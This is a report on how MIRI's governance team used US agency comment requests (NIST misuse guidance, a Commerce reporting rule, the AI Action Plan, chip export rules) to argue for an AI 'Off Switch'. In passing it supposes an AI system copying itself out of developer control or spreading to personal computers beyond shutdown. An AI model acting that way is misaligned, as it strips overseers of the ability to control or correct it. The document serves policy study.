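# How MIRI's Technical Governance Team uses US government comment requests to argue for the ability to halt AI development

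## The team, its goal of a halt, and how US comment requests work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It holds that AI systems much smarter than people would, by default, cause human extinction if anyone built them with today's methods, and it wants governments to prevent that. Its Technical Governance Team studies what a government would need in order to stop AI development and how countries could check on one another. Between March 2024 and May 2025, the team responded to a series of US agency requests for public comment on AI policy. In 2024 it commented on misuse guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on a reporting rule proposed by the Commerce Department. In 2025 it commented on the White House's AI Action Plan and on a Commerce rule about AI chip exports. These requests fall into four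 legal categories, which determine whether the agency must respond to commenters.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI was founded in 2000 and for most of its history worked on alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals are compatible with human interests. Its *Research* page now describes alignment research as "a fairly small part of our activities". MIRI began to change direction in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. It had also grown more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to hold back frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models under development, for a very long time. In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI stated its objective more bluntly, as convincing major powers to shut down frontier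 development worldwide.

Stewart's newsletter also announced the Technical Governance Team, which then consisted of its founder, Lisa Thiergart, and Peter Barnett, who had joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment. From the start, the team planned to reply to requests for comment from NIST, the EU and the UN. It hoped to grow to five to eight people by the end of 2024. Aaron Scher joined in July 2024 and specialises in verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it. David Abecassis worked in video game design and then researched US–China competition before joining. MIRI now lists Thiergart as a former research lead; she went on to found a project on data centres secure against nation-state attackers, according to MATS's profile *Lisa Thiergart*. In 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed four technical governance researchers: Abecassis, Barnett,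 Scher and Naci Cankaya.

The operation is small. MIRI (2025) projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research, a category that covers most of the governance work. It also reported that the team "regularly provides input" on government requests, so the team has continued to comment since the four submissions.

### The Halt and the Off Switch

The team describes its goals most fully in a May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Barnett and Scher (2025) define a Halt as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk. They think that could take decades. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to carry out a Halt on demand. The agenda presents the team's views rather than those of MIRI as a whole.

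The team asks for an Off Switch and a Halt separately. Barnett and Scher accept that the political will for a Halt does not exist, so their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Building an Off Switch does not commit anyone to using it. MIRI had proposed the idea before the agenda, when it announced its new strategy in early 2024 and named an off switch as the best policy goal for as long as governments would not agree to a moratorium.

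An Off Switch could have levels that differ in how long the stop lasts and which activities it covers. Barnett and Scher expect its use to involve up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any acute danger, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a long moratorium. The United States might pause alone at first if its lead over China were large enough, but Barnett and Scher consider a US-only halt unstable because other countries would eventually catch up. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as precedents, but concede that these are imperfect. The technologies governments have given up mostly had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be very useful until the point where work on it must stop.

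The agenda compares this path with three others. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human experts in every domain) and uses it to gain control over AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher reject this because too many things have to go right. The United States must keep its lead, stop theft, avoid war, keep the AI under control and avoid a power grab at home. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from April 2026, adds that winning the race would not help if the AI systems ended up in power.

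Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies develop AI and the government mostly leaves them alone. The team doubts it can last, because it expects governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. While it lasts, companies race each other, foreign states steal their models, and developers release powerful systems openly. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about some people's hope that investment in defensive technology would make open release safe, because biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against.

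In the last alternative, Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. For the threat to work, each state must be able to see what the other is doing and act before the other gains a decisive advantage. Security at the AI projects would have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher point out that this much mutual visibility might require such close coordination that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

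They rate the risks of each path as follows, where "lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something like a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

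The ratings are the team's own judgements. For anyone who accepts them, the choice doesn't depend on which danger they fear most, because the Off Switch has the lowest score, or ties for it, in every column. But those scores apply only if countries manage to build the Off Switch together. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, along with slower benefits from AI and being "not a complete strategy". The disagreement is therefore over feasibility, since someone who thinks China and the United States will never agree to inspect each other's data centres can accept every rating and still not be persuaded.

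### The case for people who doubt extinction risk

Barnett and Scher do not want support for an Off Switch to depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that governments also need to be able to monitor, evaluate and, if necessary, restrict frontier AI development to guard against terrorism, the spread of dangerous capabilities and unauthorised use. They think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity be able to stop AI development if it decided to.

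The argument works better for some parts of an Off Switch than for others. A government that worries only about spies has good reason to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run and alter it. It has much less reason to ban certain kinds of AI research. And a person who believes a halt would be a damaging mistake may not regard the ability to impose one as harmless, since governments sometimes use powers because they have them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be damaging and that an Off Switch carries some risk of abuse for authoritarian ends. To address the risk of abuse, they propose careful design and enforcement by many countries together.

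### What a halt would need

The agenda leaves the detailed design of an Off Switch as an open question. Two months later, the team listed 35 measures as possible components in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a workshop paper whose ideas the team describes as "relatively nascent". The paper sorts the measures into six groups and grades each for technological readiness. High means there are no technological hurdles, medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and low means there is no working prototype. The table gives most of the measures. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI.

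| Group | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments through makers and distributors; inspecting data centres | Gathering chips into declared data centres | Chips that can verify their own location |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories; shutting factories down verifiably | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required control hardware |
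| Compute monitoring | Limits on training compute; controls at data centres, such as kill switches for chips | Capability thresholds that trigger a set response; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Monitoring through chip hardware or software; limits on consumer computers |
| Other monitoring | Mandatory reports on capabilities; outside evaluations; whistleblower channels; espionage | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | AI systems as auditors |
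| Limiting proliferation | Access for selected users only; limits on open release of models | Security for model weights and for algorithmic secrets | Models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for new uses |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to help with banned research | Bans on named lines of research; surveillance of researchers | None |

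Fifteen of the 35 measures are graded high and eight low. The grades, which Barnett and colleagues call preliminary, cover only technology. Tracking where leading scientists work, for example, is technically simple but would still meet opposition. But several of the high-graded measures are ordinary regulation. An agency can order companies to report what their models can do, or require chip sellers to record where shipments go, without deciding anything about a halt.

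Barnett and colleagues then checked the measures against five plans for restricting AI, three from other groups and two of their own. In one of their own plans, world leaders act late, after serious harm. The other stops the production of new AI chips worldwide. Every plan needs substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most also need strong security and restrictions on open release, because it may be impossible to control copies of a dangerous model once they have spread. Barnett and colleagues want chip tracking to begin soon because they think delay will only make it harder.

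An appendix covers emergencies. Shutting down a rogue AI system would be fairly straightforward if it had stayed inside known data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, the authors are unsure that anything would work, and they suggest further study of options such as switching off parts of the electrical grid.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that all this amounts to a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". They argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require far more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all. The list came after all four submissions, so it helps a reader recognise a halt capacity in them but is not evidence of what the team had in mind when it wrote them.

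### Four kinds of request

Much of the work on an Off Switch could start in the United States. Barnett and Scher ask whether a minimal version could operate only there, and which existing agencies could run it. US agencies regularly invite the public to comment on their plans, and anyone can reply without being invited to a meeting. A comment's influence depends on what stage the agency has reached.

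A request for information (RFI) comes earliest, before the agency has drafted a policy, or at least before it has published one. The agency asks the public questions, collects the answers and then decides what to do. The White House used an RFI for the AI Action Plan. This is the best time to raise a new idea, because the agency has no published text to defend. But responses to an RFI are also the easiest comments to ignore, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules, doesn't require agencies to answer them.

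When an agency requests comment on voluntary guidance, it publishes a draft, and commenters can propose changes line by line. NIST did this with its misuse guidance. Such guidance is not binding, and the Act exempts general statements of policy from its comment procedure. Some agencies explain why they accepted or rejected a suggestion, but the Act does not require them to.

The requirements are different for a proposed rule, which is a draft of binding law. Under the Act, the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and accepts written comments. It then issues a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if accepted, would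 require changing the rule. The agency may disagree, but it must give reasons, and courts enforce this. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule during litigation because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to an objection from commenters.

Commerce's reporting rule followed a variant of this procedure because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. Regulations under that law are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the law itself requires the agency to take public comments, normally for at least 30 days, and to respond to them in writing when it publishes the final regulation. If the agency lets a proposal lapse, it doesn't have to respond.

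With an interim final rule, an agency issues a binding rule first, takes comments afterwards, and may then amend it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally needs an exemption or "good cause", such as an emergency, to skip the earlier round of comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that they answer significant adverse comments on such rules. The chip export rule was an interim final rule, but Commerce did not need to show good cause because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and its provisions on court review. The Administrative Procedure Act therefore did not require Commerce to answer comments on the chip rule. Of the team's four submissions, only the one on the reporting rule could oblige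 an agency to reply, and only if Commerce finalized the rule.

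## The 2024 comments on NIST's misuse guidance and Commerce's reporting rule

The team made four other submissions in 2024 before it commented on misuse guidance and reporting. In March, MIRI advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, that developers should release a model's weights only if they are confident this will not cause significant harm, because they cannot take the weights back. In April, MIRI told the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, that agencies should not buy a powerful AI system unless they can explain how it might cause harm and why their tests would reveal the danger. In May, MIRI asked the office of Senator Mitt Romney, who had proposed a framework on extreme AI risks with three other senators, to extend the framework to AI systems that act dangerously without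 anyone misusing them. In June, MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) recommended that NIST add misalignment, where an AI system's goals or behaviour depart from what people intend, to its draft list of risks from generative AI.

NIST's final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has twelve categories of risk, and none of them is misalignment. The draft had mentioned misaligned goals under "Human-AI Configuration". The team suggested giving them their own category and keeping the old one for problems such as over-reliance and emotional attachment. NIST's final definition of Human-AI Configuration covers roughly that narrower ground and leaves out misaligned goals, but NIST did not add a category for them. NIST explained that it had kept to risks for which there was already evidence and had not considered speculative risks from more advanced future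 systems, which are the team's main concern.

The team's June comment also included an early request for shutdown protocols to ensure that operators could deactivate a system when safety required it, even if they had strong economic or social reasons to keep it running.

### Stopping power inside companies

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, published a draft guide for developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety, for example by helping novices make biological weapons. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) covers only deliberate misuse by people. It has seven objectives, with suggested practices under each.

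NIST's draft already included some ways to stop, such as canceling a planned deployment or withdrawing a model that people were misusing. NIST also wrote that it might be appropriate to "not develop the model at all" if the available safeguards were not good enough.

On 9 September 2024, MIRI welcomed the guide but doubted that companies could carry out much of it. NIST relied heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do. The team thought the results might be too uncertain to guide decisions, now and for the foreseeable future. A test can understate a model's abilities because the testers haven't found the right way to use it. A model that can't exploit one class of software flaw may also be able to exploit another, especially if an attacker supplies the relevant documentation. NIST's list of challenges illustrated only the opposite mistake, in which a cheap test suggests a danger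 that more rigorous testing does not confirm. The team wanted NIST to recognise both mistakes and to say which of its recommended practices were not yet feasible or reliable.

Several of the team's amendments concerned halting AI development. The team wanted developers to describe their red lines, which are advance commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model shows a named capability. It said these commitments should be firm and based on specific tests. NIST's draft let each company decide what level of risk was unacceptable. The team wanted independent experts and the public to scrutinise those levels, and would have preferred qualified third parties to set or approve them.

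The team suggested that companies might need to deploy powerful models only in ways they could reverse. For example, a company that offers a model through an API, which lets customers use it online without receiving its weights, can later shut off access. The team also asked companies to prepare a protocol for quickly shutting down or withdrawing a model that turned out to be unacceptably dangerous.

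The doubts about testing complicate the red lines, because a company may cross one without knowing it if tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Reversible deployment helps, since the company can withdraw the model once someone discovers the problem, but it doesn't undo harm already done or recover stolen weights. The team also suggested that companies record their capability predictions and how accurate they proved. This record would show how far to trust the next prediction, though it would take years to build up.

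All of these measures would enable companies to stop their own work. The comment does not ask for a government off switch, chip controls or international coordination. If a government later ordered a company to withdraw its model, it would help if the company could do so within an hour, but the team did not make that argument to NIST.

### A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths

The team also recommended numerical risk thresholds, perhaps borrowed from other high-stakes industries. Its example was a commitment not to deploy a model in a way that creates more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 1,000 deaths.

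A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to check this by trial and error. Suppose each trial is a complete deployment, and a failure is a catastrophe of the size in the example. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence that the risk is lower than that, this chance has to fall below 5%:

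0.999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The company would therefore need about 3,000 deployments in a row without a catastrophe. A single failure would raise the number of deployments needed to about 4,700, and would already have killed more than 1,000 people. If the true risk were right at the limit, 3,000 trials would produce three such catastrophes on average. In any case, a company releases a particular model only once, and repeated releases wouldn't be independent, since attackers learn from earlier attempts.

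Companies have to study parts of the risk instead. They can ask experts to try to get past a model's safeguards thousands of times, or measure how much the model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task. To turn these results into a probability of mass death, they also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed, which laboratory tests can't measure. The example also doesn't distinguish between disasters above its limit, so a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a million people would satisfy it.

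The team acknowledged that there are "not currently good methods to determine whether a probabilistic threshold has been ...". It also worried that developers would use unprincipled arguments to claim they were within their limits, and that such arguments would become standard practice and spread to misalignment, where they would be even weaker. For the most severe risks, it therefore asked for an affirmative safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that its model is safe and independent assessors review the argument.

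A safety case also needs evidence, so if one were mandatory, a company that couldn't measure a model's risks couldn't deploy it. Under a numerical threshold, the same company could say that nothing shows it has crossed the limit. For a sufficiently dangerous model, requiring a safety case could amount to a stop until the science improved. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a company could decline to write a safety case.

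### What NIST changed

NIST released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. The table compares how the two drafts handle the team's main requests.

| The team's request | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines for halting development or limiting deployment | Companies define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat | Companies match expected capabilities to safeguards, with no matching step to define an unacceptable level |
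| Outside review of risk thresholds | Companies set their own | Companies apply their own risk tolerance; outside evaluators can help define general standards |
| Independently assessed safety case | Companies record why they judged a deployment acceptable | Companies also give evidence that planned safeguards are adequate, without required outside assessment |
| Franker language about uncertainty | A list of measurement problems | The same list revised, plus a statement that the methods are "still nascent" |
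| A warning that weak tests can hide capabilities | The list of challenges illustrates only false alarms | The list still illustrates only false alarms |
| API access before release of weights | A warning that companies can't easily undo a release of weights | The same warning, plus a suggestion to try a model through an API first |
| A protocol for shutting down or withdrawing models | Response plans might include restricting access | Response plans might include stronger or new safeguards; restricting access is no longer an example here |
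| Public documentation by default | Companies can share documents with the public or chosen parties | Companies can also keep them as internal records |

The team's comments fared best on uncertainty and API access. NIST now acknowledged that companies might be unable to fully achieve some of its objectives, given the state of the science. It also advised them to consider how immature some measurement methods were.

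NIST, however, weakened its advice on stopping. In July it suggested that companies consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a risky deployment, but in January it mentioned only modifying or delaying it. It replaced the option of not developing a model at all with "delaying the development of the model". It raised the threshold at which a company might discontinue a model from "significant" misuse risk to "sufficiently extreme" risk. NIST kept its advice to adjust or halt development while the risk of unauthorised access to a model's weights remained too high. It also kept its suggestion of drills for dangerous misuse, but only where the level of risk made them appropriate.

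The changes that the team would have welcomed can't be credited to its comment alone. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts had sent feedback. Like the team, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked NIST to recognise the limits of current measurement. SIIA wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking, while the team thought uncertainty called for more caution and sometimes for not releasing a model widely.

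Other commenters got more of what they wanted. In its summary of the revisions, NIST emphasizes "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, and making the guide useful for developers who release their weights openly. The AI Alliance, another group that commented on the first draft, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. The guide was still an active project in August 2025, according to a March 2026 update to Werner's news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). It is unclear whether NIST has worked on it since.

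### Commerce's reporting rule

The reporting rule would have been compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published its proposal on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden had directed Commerce to use its powers under the Defense Production Act to collect information about powerful AI models and large computing clusters.

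A company would have to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It would also have to report if it built or obtained a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. Running nonstop at 10²⁰ operations per second, a cluster would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

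Companies would notify BIS every quarter of anything above these thresholds that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions about training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, safety test results, and other safety or national security matters. Companies would have 30 days to answer.

BIS wanted the information to make sure American industry could supply the military with reliable AI. The reports would help the government decide, among other things, whether it needed to "stimulate development" of these models. The team wanted much of the same information for nearly the opposite reason. In its comment of 11 October 2024, MIRI said the reports could be crucial to being able to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development". This was much more direct than its comment to NIST a month earlier. Still, the team asked only for information, not for the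 power to order a shutdown or for an international halt.

The executive order already required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but the proposed list of question topics had no separate entry for clusters. The team suggested adding one that would cover an inventory of the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, how they were connected, plans for expansion, and records of any hardware sold or disposed of in the previous six months. Operators would also report on customers who bought significant amounts of compute, including some below the reporting threshold, in case they were trying to avoid the rule.

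Other questions concerned emergencies. Cluster operators would describe each step of a complete shutdown, where someone could carry it out, and the chain of command for ordering it. AI developers would say who could stop dangerous development or deployment, what criteria they would use, and whether they had practised. The team pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework called for drills at least once a year.

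To show why shutdown plans matter, the team cited a fire at a data centre in France, where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because there was no universal cut-off. The example shows that an operator may be unable to shut down quickly even when everyone wants it to. In a halt, the operator might also be unwilling to shut down, its customers might move their work to another site, and the government would need legal authority to make the operator comply.

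A government carrying out a halt would need most of the cluster information. It can't inspect or close a data centre it doesn't know about. Chip inventories and sales records would help it notice if hardware had been moved, and customer records would show who was training models on rented machines. Officials could use the shutdown steps and chain of command to work out whom to call and what to ask for, and drills would show whether the plan worked. These are all parts of what the team later called an Off Switch. Answers to the team's questions about new training methods and forecasts of AI capabilities would help a government decide when to stop rather than how. Even complete answers would leave a large gap, because the rule did not cover foreign companies' clusters abroad.

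The team also suggested that a company that unexpectedly decided to start a large training run between reports should tell BIS promptly, perhaps within a week. Otherwise a developer could begin a risky run just after filing its quarterly report. The team expected that BIS would need to lower the training threshold, because the compute required to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the compute and would not have to report the run. The team accepted that training compute was an imperfect measure but thought it was the best one available.

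Companies had grounds to object to the burden and the thresholds. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The team's list, which included electricity contracts, employee vetting, recent security incidents and details of staff who had left, would probably take much longer to answer. The team did not estimate the burden. Cloud companies would also have to know what customers were using their machines for, which some customers would consider intrusive.

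Lower thresholds would bring in more companies, including some with fewer resources. BIS seems to have had a different kind of adjustment in mind, since it expected its own updates to the thresholds to limit how many additional companies the rule covered. Collecting so much sensitive information in one place would also create a risk of leaks. The team acknowledged that a leak would be a serious security problem for data centres, but did not accept sensitivity as a reason to report less. It proposed different levels of confidentiality, with the strictest for algorithmic secrets and the locations of model weights.

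BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so it never had to answer these arguments. The revocation ended the requirement that Commerce write the rule, but left the Defense Production Act in place. It is unclear whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal. BIS had already collected some of this information once, through a mandatory survey it sent to companies in January 2024, and the proposed rule would have made the reporting continuous.

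## The 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan and the chip export rule

Three days after he revoked Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House's science office, then asked the public what the plan should contain. Its request went out on 6 February 2025 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Anyone could submit up to 15 pages on any AI topic by 15 March.

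Commenters had to agree that the government could reuse their text, including in the plan, without attribution. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

### What MIRI asked the White House for

MIRI replied on 14 March, the day before the deadline. *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (MIRI, 2025) summarizes the submission, which told the White House openly that AI poses existential risks to humanity. The submission discussed expanding the government's capacity, keeping the United States ahead technologically, coordinating with China on AI governance and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. On its research page, MIRI also mentions export controls and research into verification. The team had published a long report on verification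 the previous November, so it was asking the government to support work it was already doing.

Neither description contains the words "halt" or "off switch." All of these requests except US leadership clearly fit into the Off Switch that the team described less than two months later, but MIRI's summary presents them as good policy in their own right. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit worried about extinction, was more direct and put a moratorium first in its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025).

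### Does the advice hold if extinction is unlikely?

MIRI emphasised that its recommendations would strengthen US AI governance "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". This was a sensible argument to make to an administration that had just revoked its predecessor's AI safety order. It is also a strong claim, and a little notation shows how strong. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that AI will cause human extinction if governments do nothing. For that official, the value of a measure is roughly

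p × E + O − C

where *E* is how much the measure helps if the extinction danger is real, *O* is its other benefits, and *C* is its cost. For the measure to be worthwhile whatever the value of *p*, it has to be worthwhile when *p* is zero, so *O* must exceed *C*. *E* also can't be so negative that the measure becomes harmful as *p* rises.

Even an official who worries only about cyberattacks or biological weapons has reason to support building government capacity, because they need staff who can test a model and understand the results. Export controls also appeal to people who care mainly about military competition with China.

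Verification research is harder to justify this way, since a government that never intends to sign an AI agreement gains little from learning how to check one. But some of the technology, such as chips that can prove their location, would help export officers find smuggled hardware as well as help treaty inspectors. Coordination with China could appeal to someone who fears an accidental war, but an official who wants American dominance would see any limit on American AI as a drawback.

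People who agree about extinction disagree about limits on the spread of AI. Such limits make it harder for terrorists to get a dangerous model, but they also restrict customers and researchers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a comment on chip exports that American success depends on spreading models around the world, because developers learn from how people use them. Someone with that view may think *C* is larger than *O*, and if they also think *p* is tiny, hearing that the limits would help prevent extinction won't change their mind.

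Barnett and Scher argue to sceptics that halt capacities also guard against dangers such as terrorism. This works for someone who worries about those dangers, but it doesn't answer the objection about cost. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their agenda raised another difficulty, that war and misuse are very different in scale from extinction and policymakers may have to trade one against another. For example, enforcing a halt on an unwilling country could make extinction less likely but war more likely, and an official's estimate of *p* would then matter a great deal.

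### Capacities that also serve a race

*E* could be negative for some of these requests. A government that can test models, protect their weights and deny chips to its rivals has much of what it needs either to stop AI development or to race. The US National Project, which the team rates as carrying a high risk of losing control of AI, would rely on all three. If export controls and a bigger technological lead made the US government more inclined to pursue that project, those two recommendations would look worse the more an official worried about extinction.

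The list supports a halt through its requests for verification research and coordination with China. But the White House can choose among the recommendations in an RFI submission, so it could adopt the export controls without the rest.

The team's later work offers a reason to build the capacities anyway. In *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 report, MIRI argues that governments that later want to slow or stop advanced AI may no longer be able to. If so, a government that waits for the political will to halt before it builds these capacities may start too late. This makes the gamble more attractive to someone who already wants a halt, but a government could still use the same tools to race.

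Keeping a US lead is similarly in tension with seeking China's cooperation. China has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it behind the US, and export controls give it a reason to build its own chip industry, whose chips would be harder for Americans to track. A government that has worked hard for a lead may also be reluctant to give it up.

On the other hand, rivals have signed arms control agreements before, and a lead in AI can help a country reach one. A country far enough ahead could risk pausing first, and it could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections, although MIRI's summary does not mention such a trade. In November 2025 the team drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Verification is a key part of the draft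 because the parties lack trust. MIRI has also published a memo of Chinese statements about global AI governance, which it reads as a consistent willingness to engage since at least 2017. Such statements are easy to make and don't show that China would let foreigners inspect its data centres, but they do count against the assumption that it would refuse to talk.

Given these replies, the two requests are compatible only if the United States is willing to trade its lead for an agreement at some point, but the White House had asked for ways to extend that lead.

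### What the White House adopted

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance that America must win. The table compares the subjects MIRI raised with the plan's full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces.

| MIRI's subject | The final plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity | Federal testing of frontier models for national security risks; recruitment of AI researchers; preparation for AI incidents | Close |
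| US leadership | The purpose of the whole plan | Close |
| Export controls | New controls on parts for chipmaking equipment; more monitoring of where chips end up; pressure on allies to adopt US controls | Close |
| Verification research | Exploring location checks on AI chips, but no research on checking an international agreement | Slight |
| Limits on dangerous proliferation | Help for companies to protect AI from theft, but encouragement for open-weight models | Mixed |
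| Coordination with China | Efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Opposite |

The location checks come closest to providing a way to halt AI development. The White House told the Commerce Department and others to explore using location features on advanced chips to make sure they "are not in countries of concern". The team rated such chips low in technological readiness that same month, so anyone could do little more than explore the idea right away. Export officers want to know that a chip is not in China, but a government enforcing a halt would need to know where every large group of chips is, including those in Texas and those that Chinese companies make themselves.

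The White House assigned model testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which had written the misuse guidance. The center is to evaluate frontier systems with their developers for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan gives it no power to delay or block a model that does badly. The plan also calls for federal agencies and industry to develop standards and equipment for teams that respond when AI systems fail. This work is meant to protect critical services, and the plan includes no procedure for ordering a developer to shut down.

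One proposal would have the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. The department wants this access so that it can use more AI during a war, but officials would need the same contacts and some of the same legal groundwork to halt AI development.

The White House largely disagreed with MIRI about limiting the spread of AI. It did want stronger protection against spies and insider threats, and data centres for military and intelligence work that could withstand the most capable foreign attackers. But it left decisions about open release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards. Security against theft can't limit the spread of an open model, because anyone can download it.

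The plan gives China no role as a partner. It calls for gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects, testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and using American diplomacy to "counter authoritarian influence". It also favours agreements among groups of allies over treaty bodies.

The overlap on testing, security and export controls doesn't show that MIRI persuaded anyone, because several other groups had asked for the same things:

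- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* announced a submission that also backed export controls and chip location checks, and presented its advice as a way to protect US leadership.
- IFP, a think tank focused on innovation, asked for the capacity to evaluate American and rival models and for better export control enforcement.
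- METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recommended better security at leading developers and formal standards for measuring capabilities.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted export controls, incident response and model evaluations among its own proposals in the plan, according to MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

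Officials might have included all of these without reading any comments, since each fits the goal of staying ahead of China. They left out verification for international agreements and coordination with Beijing, which are more distinctive of MIRI.

### The Diffusion Rule

MIRI's other 2025 comment concerned a Biden administration rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It took effect immediately, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Comments were also due on 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

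The rule divided the world into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Everyone else fell into a large middle group with limits, which BIS set in terms of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip:

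- A company could receive about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Data centre operators could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and reported extensively to the US government. Trusted cloud companies could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25% in the group as a whole.

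Even trusted companies could not build the largest data centres in much of the world. BIS also controlled model weights that developers keep private, if training took 10²⁶ operations or more. ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still export such weights to most places. Models with openly available weights were exempt.

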